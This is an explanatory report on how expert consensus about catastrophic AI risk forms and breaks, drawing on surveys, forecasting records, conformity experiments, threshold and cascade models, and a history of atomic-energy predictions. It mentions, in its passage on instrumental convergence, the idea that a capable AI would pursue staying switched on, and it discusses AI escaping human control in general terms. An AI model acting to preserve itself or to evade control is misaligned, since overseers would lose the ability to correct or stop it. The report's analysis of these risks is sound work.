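# Expert consensus on AI risk: how it forms, how social pressure holds it in place, and how it breaks

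## Who the experts and elites are, and what they disagree about

Expert consensus on AI risk is wide agreement among people with relevant knowledge about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (covered by Axios in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). Thirteen months later, the leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord on AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

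AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of a society or of humanity, including through loss of human control. Biased hiring software and lost jobs are real concerns, but this definition excludes them. Even under this definition, people have different events in mind. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints the standard survey question for AI researchers, which is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the odds of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, but much of humanity might survive such an event.

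An expert consensus also differs from an institution's official position, which a president or chief executive can change quickly. It differs too from an elite narrative, a simple account of an issue that officials, executives, leading scientists and major media repeat and treat as the sensible view. Sacks's post and the accord belong to these two categories, and neither measured what researchers thought.

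### Four claims under one name

People who argue about AI risk tend to run together at least four claims:

- Very capable AI is near.
- Such AI could escape human control.
- The chance of catastrophe is large enough to act on.
- AI development should slow down.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the next. Sacks's post and the accord contradict each other less than they seem to. The post was mainly about the fear that one company's model would dominate all the others, and under the accord the companies agreed to outside audits and kept building.

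The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that paired AI specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that both groups thought powerful AI likely, but the specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. In a population of eight billion, even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, so someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate could still want governments to treat the risk as urgent.

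Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning whether they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Those views are compatible, but a headline about what "most experts" believe would leave out the people who hold both.

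Views on whether AI could escape control range from calling it a remote possibility to that of the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Probabilities are hard to compare because speakers attach different conditions to them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from current or former company researchers that can't be meaningfully averaged: more than 10% within a decade, about 50% with no date given, and 70% within three years if nobody regulates or coordinates a slowdown.

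A person's view of the danger does not determine whether they support slowing AI development. Someone can think the danger is grave but oppose a slowdown because a rival country would carry on, or can want a slowdown to protect jobs. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is only indirect evidence of how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

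*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a set of language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview programme. The models split each argument into premises of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. The researchers then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, to find the premises on which they differed. Forecasts and causal beliefs divided the two sides, but current facts rarely did. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent machine learning researcher who puts the risk near zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%, agree about what today's systems can do and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

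The guests of one podcast are an unusual sample. But if the finding holds more widely, it matters for the rest of this report, because nobody can look up the answer to a forecast, and people rely more on what their colleagues seem to think when they can't check for themselves.

### Whose agreement people call consensus

Both sides have claimed expert support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) poses a significant threat. It cites a 2023 statement with hundreds of well-known signatories, one eminent scientist's personal estimate, remarks by three company heads, and a survey in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These are four different kinds of evidence about different people,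 and 38% is a minority. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, likewise wrote of a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community "and beyond it", then listed "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the objections to answer. The two claims can both be true if they describe different groups.

Machine learning researchers develop the methods behind current AI and publish them at conferences such as NeurIPS. Most large surveys of "AI experts" are sent to them. AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from doing harm, including how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Their field is much smaller, and many of them entered it because they were already worried, so their agreement that the danger is serious partly reflects who joined. Surveys can have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists,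 notes that experts who volunteer for questions about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. In an extreme case, the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with a median of 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years in between, but much of the gap surely came from who chose to attend.

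Employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have used systems that no outsider has seen. Many also own a stake in their company, and employees who speak out may lose their jobs. Executives have the same inside knowledge but speak for the company, with regulators, customers and investors listening. The groups overlap. Evan Hubinger, who heads the alignment work at Anthropic, is both a company employee and a safety researcher, so a careless count of "experts who are worried" would include him twice.

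Forecasters have a method and a track record but usually no special knowledge of AI. Officials make or advise on policy, and their public statements tend to follow their government's line. Few have built an AI system; Sacks, for example, came to the White House as a technology founder and investor. Commentators are everyone else with an audience, including journalists, podcast hosts, campaigners and academics from other disciplines. Yampolskiy complains that "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists get a hearing in debates about AI safety, which is a rude but fairly accurate description of the talk shows.

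In this report, elites are the officials, executives, famous scientists and leading journalists whose statements reach a wide audience. Some of them are experts, but most experts are unknown outside their subfield.

### Building AI and forecasting its effects

Yampolskiy compares AI expertise to construction, where a person who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put the emergency exits. He is a partisan in this debate, but Field's survey gives the comparison some support. Every respondent knew machine learning algorithms by more than name, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a capable system would pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal.

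Field goes further and suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing this literature than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between respondents. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about a subject tend to read about it. The safety researchers' average scores are all exact sevenths, so there were probably seven of them.

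Knowing the arguments about safety doesn't make anyone a good forecaster either. Predicting what advanced AI will do to the world requires judging how quickly companies will deploy it, whether anyone would notice a system misbehaving, how a government would respond, and how well defences would hold. Training neural networks gives a person no practice at most of that. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, but still counted them among the people best placed to make an educated guess. An earlier survey paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives reasons for both judgements. Political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-running study, and scientific breakthroughs look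 harder to foresee than elections. On the other hand, progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and an average of many guesses usually beats a single one.

Some forecasts can now be checked against results. In Epoch AI's *how well did forecasters predict 2025 ai progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%, though the same forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers underestimated it too. In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems,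 a set of famous open questions in mathematics, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Company leaders, who had the clearest motive to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic.

These scores are relevant to the claim that very capable AI is near. They are much less relevant to whether it could escape control, since a person may be right about how fast AI will advance and wrong about how well people can control it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. Nobody will ever have a track record of forecasting human extinction.

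### What people think, say, and think that others think

Koçak and colleagues caution that their podcast study analysed the reasoning guests expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. Discussing that gap requires six terms, all of which an office meeting can illustrate.

Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, means stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of expected social penalties or rewards. Suppose Maria privately believes that her team's Monday meeting wastes an hour, and would say so on an anonymous form. When the manager asks each person at the meeting, she publicly states that it is useful, because she expects a complaint to lose her the manager's goodwill. If she had meant her praise on Monday and changed her mind on Tuesday, her public statement would still differ from her new private belief,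 but this would not be preference falsification because she said what she believed at the time.

Maria has also heard the other seven praise the meeting, and concludes that most of them like it. This is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. Suppose she's wrong, and six of the seven are in the same position as Maria. Then seven of the eight dislike the meeting, but each of them thinks most of the others like it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not.

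Now the manager runs an anonymous poll and emails the result to each person separately, without mentioning that anyone else will get it. All eight learn that seven of them dislike the meeting, so the pluralistic ignorance is gone. But Maria may well keep quiet, because as far as she can tell, the others still think they are alone in disliking it and won't back her up. If the manager instead reads the result aloud at the table, everyone knows it, everyone sees that everyone else has heard it, everyone knows that too, and so on. The result is then common knowledge, and complaining carries little risk.

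Preference falsification can persist without pluralistic ignorance. Everyone in an office may know that everyone else hates a meeting, but pretend to like it because the manager is vindictive. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without falsification, if nobody asks and each person takes the others' attendance as approval. Pressure can make people hide approval too, as when the one person who enjoys meetings complains about them because complaining is the fashion in that office.

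All of this is difficult to observe among AI experts because it depends on views they keep private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he heard the same people express fear, in a post that Zeteo reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). This is one person's account, and he gives no names. It also describes people toning down a view, which is milder than denying it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, says on the page of its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult to voice and that it kept the statement short to get around this. A public list of signatures also works partly like the poll read aloud, since each signatory can see who else signed.

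Second-order beliefs are easier to measure, because researchers can ask people to guess their peers' answers and then compare the guesses with the real ones. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did this on a related question, the chance of digital minds by 2040. The professional forecasters guessed that their group's median would be 30.4%, which was too high, but there were only seven of them.

### Why people agree, and whether they are right

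None of the six terms helps determine whether the Monday meeting is useful. A new colleague who hears the grumbling and decides the meeting is a waste of time has picked up her belief socially, but she may be right. Most people know that bacteria cause disease because somebody told them. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

Where a belief came from affects how much weight other people should give it. If a group would have agreed whatever the truth was, its agreement is not evidence for or against the view.

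When there is a plausible explanation for why people hold a view, it is easy to forget that the explanation doesn't show whether the view is true. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers who dismiss the risk do so because their salaries, stock options and reputations depend on AI development going ahead, and because a machine that outperforms them threatens their self-esteem. If he is right, that is a reason to discount their reassurances, but it doesn't change how controllable an advanced AI system would be. A sceptic could similarly say that safety researchers chose the field because they were afraid and get their grants from people who share the fear, but that has no bearing on whether anyone could switch such a system off.

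## How groups agree, and stop agreeing, without new evidence

Members of a group may agree because they examined the same evidence and drew the same conclusion. Since the 1950s, psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied several other ways groups reach agreement. People may change their minds after watching others, or they may change only what they say. The difference affects how long the agreement is likely to last.

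### One person against a unanimous group

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch gathered groups of seven to nine male college students for what he called a task in judging lengths. He showed them one line on a card and three lines on another, and each student said aloud which of the three matched the first. The answer was obvious, since the wrong lines were usually off by an inch or more. But all the students except one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first.

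In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported that 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time on 12 rigged comparisons, while 37 other students who wrote their answers down alone made errors less than 1% of the time. Twenty-nine of the 123 never gave in, six gave in on all 12 comparisons, and the median subject gave in on three. Most answers were correct, and Asch insisted that the sight of the lines had influenced his subjects more than the majority had.

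In a 1955 article, Asch reported how the size and unanimity of the majority affected his subjects. One opponent had almost no effect. Two led subjects to err 13.6% of the time and three 31.8%, but adding more, up to 15, made little further difference. Unanimity mattered much more. When Asch gave the subject a partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. They still fell, to 9%, when the partner disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off than theirs.

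In another version, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subject's errors jumped to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, a respected dissenter who recants may strengthen a consensus more than one who falls silent.

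Asch interviewed everyone afterwards. Some of those who had yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some went along to avoid spoiling his results, and some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide. Only the first group had changed their minds, but wrong answers from all three groups count equally as errors.

Later attempts to repeat Asch's experiment gave mixed results. In 1980 Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer tested British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry and saw one conforming answer in 396 trials. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader published a Swiss replication in which the error rate was 33%, close to Asch's, and fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers. The effect seems to be real but to depend on who the subjects are and what they have at stake. These subjects could check their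 answers by looking at the lines, whereas people making forecasts about AI have no such check. An experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in 1955 found that people rely more on others' judgements when they are less sure of their own.

Asch had to instruct his majority to be wrong, but in 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley showed that a group can mislead itself without instructions. They asked people to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent in the wall. According to *Bystander Apathy*, an online essay about the experiment, 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. When three real subjects sat together with no actors, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups.

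If three people each independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, so the subjects were holding each other back. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* sets out Latané and Darley's two explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes somebody else will act. The other is social inhibition. A person unsure whether the smoke is dangerous looks at the others while trying to appear calm, sees two calm faces, and concludes that it is probably harmless. The others are doing the same, which produces pluralistic ignorance.

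The result does not extend to every emergency. The Skeptoid podcast quotes a study of video footage of public fights, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and most often when many people were present. One plausible reason for the difference is that a fight is unmistakable, while smoke from a vent could be steam. If so, passive companions have the most influence when nobody is sure that there is an emergency. A larger crowd also contains more people who might step in.

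### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled how such reactions add up in a large crowd. He gave each person a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as more people join, but he thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, migration and walking out of a boring lecture.

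In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a lone troublemaker.

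The general rule fits on one line. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are at or below x, and r(t) the share who have acted by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r, because everyone whom that share could persuade has already acted.

Granovetter also tried a bell curve, since evenly spaced thresholds may look contrived. He kept the average threshold at 25 out of 100 and varied only how widely people differed around it. About six people end up rioting when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly all 100 do when it is just above. He found no sociological reason for the jump, which happens because the small change closes the last gap in the chain of people joining.

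Two nearly identical groups can therefore behave in opposite ways, and an observer who infers what people think from what they did will often be wrong. A profession in which nobody has signed a public warning may contain almost as many worried people as one in which everybody has. Chance also affects how crowds drawn from the same population behave. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where the thresholds are evenly spread. About 37% of them would contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% would contain one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1. So more than half would produce at most one rioter.

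In the basic model, everyone sees everyone else and gives them equal weight. When Granovetter let people give more weight to their friends, the full riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter. Status can matter in the same way. In a respectability cascade, people of increasingly high status take up a disreputable idea, and each person considers who has already spoken as well as how many have.

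Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that when individual behaviour is slightly random, the model's outcome depends less on the exact list of thresholds. In the crowd that stalled at one rioter, for example, if any bystander throws a stone on impulse, there are two rioters. The people with threshold 2 then join, and the rest of the crowd follows. Real people don't have fixed thresholds, so the one-person example probably exaggerates how fragile such outcomes are.

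### Copying other people for good reasons

Granovetter took the thresholds as given. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that careful people with no wish to conform, and no fear of anyone, could still copy one another into a mistake. They called the process an informational cascade. It starts when someone's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to do the same whatever their own evidence suggests.

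Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has one private signal, a piece of evidence that is correct with probability p, where p is more than a half. Everyone sees what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

The first person follows their own signal, and the second can work out that signal from the first person's choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. When the first two choices match, the third person knows that the first person had a signal in favour of that choice and that the second probably did. Together these outweigh the third person's single signal, so the third person copies them. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have made that choice whatever their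 own signal was, so the fourth and everyone after them are in the same position as the third and also copy.

The probability that the crowd ends up right takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that the practice is in fact good. The first two people both adopt it if the first has a correct signal (probability p) and the second either has a correct signal too (probability p) or has a wrong one and the coin lands on adoption (probability (1 − p)/2). So a correct cascade starts after two people with probability

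p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = p(p + 1)/2.

The first two make different choices with probability p(1 − p). Their signals then cancel and the third person starts afresh, as if nobody had chosen. Since the process repeats until a cascade starts, the probability of ending in the correct one is the chance of a correct start divided by the chance of any start:

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

With p = 0.6 this comes to about 63%. Someone who ignored everyone else and followed their own signal would be right 60% of the time, so watching even a thousand predecessors adds only three percentage points. If 100 people instead wrote their signals on slips of paper and took a majority vote, they would be right about 98% of the time. The group in a cascade does worse because nearly all of its members' information stays private. Even when signals are right 80% of the time, they still lead to the wrong cascade about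 14% of the time.

Abhijit Banerjee published a similar result the same year. In his model, people look for the one correct point on a line and gain nothing from coming close. Some have no signal, and those who have one cannot tell whether it is exactly right or worthless. A point that someone else has already chosen may be correct, so people copy it, and a whole population can settle on the wrong one.

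Cascades are easy to break, and often wrong, because they rest on very little information. Suppose each private signal is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6). A person who sees the first two people adopt a practice should put the chance that it is good at 63%. If that person's own signal is negative, the figure drops to 53%, which is still enough to follow the others. Now suppose someone publishes a single negative test result that is no more reliable than one private signal. The next person starts at 53% instead of 63%, and a negative signal of their own lowers the figure to about 43%, so they refuse. This happens whether two people or two million have already adopted, because everyone after the second contributed no information.

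Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishment, which usually gets stronger as more people conform. They also calculated how much occasional public evidence helps. With p = 0.75, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person is 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

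The model also suggests that a slightly better informed person should not speak first. If the first person's signal is even a little more reliable than everyone else's, all the others copy that person, and the whole crowd's agreement rests on one person's evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the three decades of research that followed, mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. This kept the juniors from simply following the most respected judge.

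Full cascades of this kind usually require coarse choices, such as yes or no. According to the 2021 survey, when people can choose any point on a scale, their choices usually reveal at least a little of their private evidence, so later people keep learning. An expert who gives a probability of catastrophe tells colleagues more than one who signs or declines to sign a letter, and one who also publishes the reasons tells them more still. But the calculation assumes that each person's private evidence is independent, which isn't true of experts who have read the same papers.

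Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory and published the results in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and another held two dark and one light. They picked an urn at random, and students took turns looking privately at one ball drawn from it and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Each ball was put back before the next draw, so a student who relied only on the ball would be right two times in three. Cascades formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

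Other evidence suggests that people copy less than the model implies. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 such experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one. A perfectly rational participant would do so whenever the odds were better than even. This stubbornness costs the individual money, but it helps later participants, because a person who follows their own signal reveals it to them.

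Outside the laboratory nobody can see the private signals, so cascades are much harder to identify. The 1992 paper describes a New Mexico village where 84 growers learned of a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their own. The share who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. This could be a cascade that broke, but the villagers had also decided that the new corn tasted worse, which is new evidence.

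### Hidden opinions and sudden collapse

Everyone in an informational cascade sincerely holds the view they express. Timur Kuran built a model of people who hide their real views, which he called preference falsification, the term used in the story of the Monday meeting. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders but later look inevitable to historians.

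Each person in the model privately leans towards the government or the opposition, on a scale x from 0 to 1, and must publicly support one of them. A person gains more approval and protection from a camp the more supporters it has, but loses more integrity the further their public position is from their private one. Nobody expects their own choice to decide the outcome, so they consider only how it will affect them personally.

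Suppose the reward for joining a camp equals its share of public support, and integrity counts for just as much. If a share S of the population publicly supports the opposition, and a person privately opposes the government with strength x on a scale from 0 to 1, then siding with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) to that person and siding with the opposition is worth S + x. The person switches to the opposition when S passes 1 − x, which is their threshold in Granovetter's sense. Someone with x = 0.9 speaks out once 10% of the population has done so, and someone with x = 0.6 waits for 40%.

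If everyone in the country has a private opinion of 0.6, everyone would prefer the opposition, but with S at zero everyone publicly supports the government. A survey that asked for names would show unanimous loyalty. If something then made people expect 40% of their neighbours to defect, they would all have reason to switch at once, even though nobody's private opinion had changed. In a population with more varied opinions, people switch one after another, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do the same, a process called a preference cascade.

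Kuran's main historical example was Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, predicted victory in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive. In December 1978 his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) applied the same reasoning to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about how easily those governments could fall. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (Kuran, 1995) extended the theory well beyond revolutions.

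Social pressure can change direction when a consensus collapses. As the shah weakened, some of his supporters moved to Khomeini's side. Some of them presumably still preferred the shah, so the new majority, like the old one, included people who were hiding their views. If fear of ridicule once kept worried AI researchers quiet, a large public show of worry could later silence those who think the danger is exaggerated. The size of the new majority would not show how many of its members had been worried all along.

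Surprise is weak evidence for Kuran's theory, however. Intelligence agencies may fail to foresee a revolution because people hid their views, because the agencies asked the wrong people, or because opinions changed within months. Kuran observed that a revolution uncovers so many conflicts that a writer with a little imagination can find support for almost any explanation of it, and this applies to his own explanation too.

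### Scares that feed on themselves

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein combined sincere and insincere copying to explain how the public comes to fear particular risks. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a danger, examples become easier to recall, so more people believe in it and talk about it. Others keep their doubts to themselves because doubting has become disreputable. Kuran and Sunstein called the combined process an availability cascade, and used the term availability entrepreneurs for activists who try to start one.

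Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 the local newspaper ran alarming stories about it. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door, organised the homeowners and kept the story in the news, once by taking coffins to the state capitol. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency and soon called the site a "time bomb". The governor, in a close race for re-election, promised to move 239 families. When some scientists said the dangers were overblown, people accused them of joining a cover-up.

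In 1980 someone leaked a government study to the press before other scientists had reviewed it. The study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and specialists later rejected it as flawed. An expert panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the claims of serious harm, but it had little influence. That year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, at a planned cost of $1.6 billion over five years. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had found no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples of soil, air and water.

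Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk. They relied mainly on Gibbs's own books and on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's account, and chose the case because they thought the fear unjustified. But their theory doesn't require the fear to be false. They acknowledged that these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems, and they counted the civil rights movement among their examples. A campaign to make a danger seem absurd could work in much the same way, if the only examples people recall are failed predictions of doom.

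### Do people join because others have joined?

Models since Granovetter's assume that people become more willing to do something as more people do it. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established habit. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and they earned money if they proposed the same name for it. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added participants instructed to keep proposing the same alternative name, whatever the others did. These participants failed to change the group's habit when they made up less than about a quarter of it, but at about a quarter or more, most of the others switched to the new name.

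The experiment does not show that 25% is the tipping point for social change in general, though people now often quote it that way. The participants were choosing a name, so there was no right answer. They lost only a few cents for a mismatch and had no employer to fear. They also gained directly from matching others, as drivers do from keeping to the same side of the road. In the researchers' own model, the tipping point depends on how many past rounds people remember.

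A field experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite of what the threshold models assume. Before a protest march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students whether they planned to go and how many fellow students they expected to go. The researchers then told some of the students how many actually planned to. Students who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to march. They seem to have reasoned that they weren't needed. This is the same diffusion of responsibility that Latané and Darley suspected in the smoke-filled room.

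The two results can both be true if people act for different reasons. As more people join, someone who wants to avoid standing out feels safer, but someone who wants to make a difference feels less needed. An AI researcher who hears that 500 colleagues have signed a warning could react either way.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A panel of experts might all publicly dismiss a danger for any of these reasons. An anonymous questionnaire would help distinguish some of these explanations. If the experts are hiding their views, their anonymous answers will differ from their public ones. If they are in an informational cascade, their anonymous answers will match their public ones, because they believe them, though they may report low confidence and cite one another rather than evidence. If each expert is uneasy but reassured by the others' calm, they will admit to some unease and guess that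 their colleagues feel less.

One good public study can end an informational cascade, but it may do nothing to a consensus that rests on fear of punishment. People who already disagree privately don't need persuading, but they do need to know that others will back them up. A single open dissenter may show them this even with poor arguments, as the man who chose the worst line did in Asch's experiment.

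The theories also differ about who is likely to dissent first. In Kuran's model, it is people with the strongest private views and those whom the majority can hurt least. Granovetter expected teachers with tenure to be more willing to strike than those without it, and an AI company employee who would lose a job and shares by speaking has the same reason to wait as an untenured teacher. In an informational cascade, the most likely dissenter is someone with better evidence than everyone else.

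These tests need information from before the change, and usually nobody collected it. Thresholds are invisible until people act, and afterward it is always possible to find a set of thresholds that would have produced the outcome, whatever it was. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) describes cascade models as one of the strongest currents in the debate over what caused the Arab Spring, a debate that took place after the uprisings had begun. People's memories don't help much, because after a collapse everyone has a motive to say they had agreed with the winning side all along.

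People may also have changed their minds because the facts changed. AI systems improved quickly in the same years in which public positions on AI risk shifted, so a sudden wave of statements, such as the warnings from AI company employees in September 2026, could come from new evidence, a preference cascade or both. We can't tell which from how fast the wave spread. Anonymous surveys, private messages and dated forecasts from before the wave began are better evidence, because they record what people thought when it was still risky to say so openly.

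## Institutions that reversed a confident position, 1933 to 2005

An institutional reversal happens when an official or professional body abandons a position it had stated with confidence. Experts left speeches, letters and reports dated before the reversals on atomic energy, stomach ulcers and Iraq's weapons.

### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about transmutation, the turning of one element into another. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as saying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), left out the qualification and called such hopes "the merest moonshine". The report may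 still have reflected his view, because according to his biographer A. S. Eve, Rutherford added that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

Rutherford had good grounds. In 1932 two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, whereas a chemical reaction releases only a few. But only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, so at a million electronvolts per proton, each split would take about six million times as much energy as it released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator.

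Most famous physicists who spoke on the subject agreed with him. Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned, the more remote the goal seemed. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, disagreed and called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought charged particles would not work, but a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more of them would. Rutherford was less sure than he sounded. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in a 1936 lecture he acknowledged that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities".

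The most persistent dissenter was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring and had never worked in nuclear physics. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled reading about the speech in a newspaper and thinking about it as he walked around London. While crossing a street, he realised that some element might give off two neutrons each time it absorbed one. The result would be a nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron would become two, then four, and after 80 doublings about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

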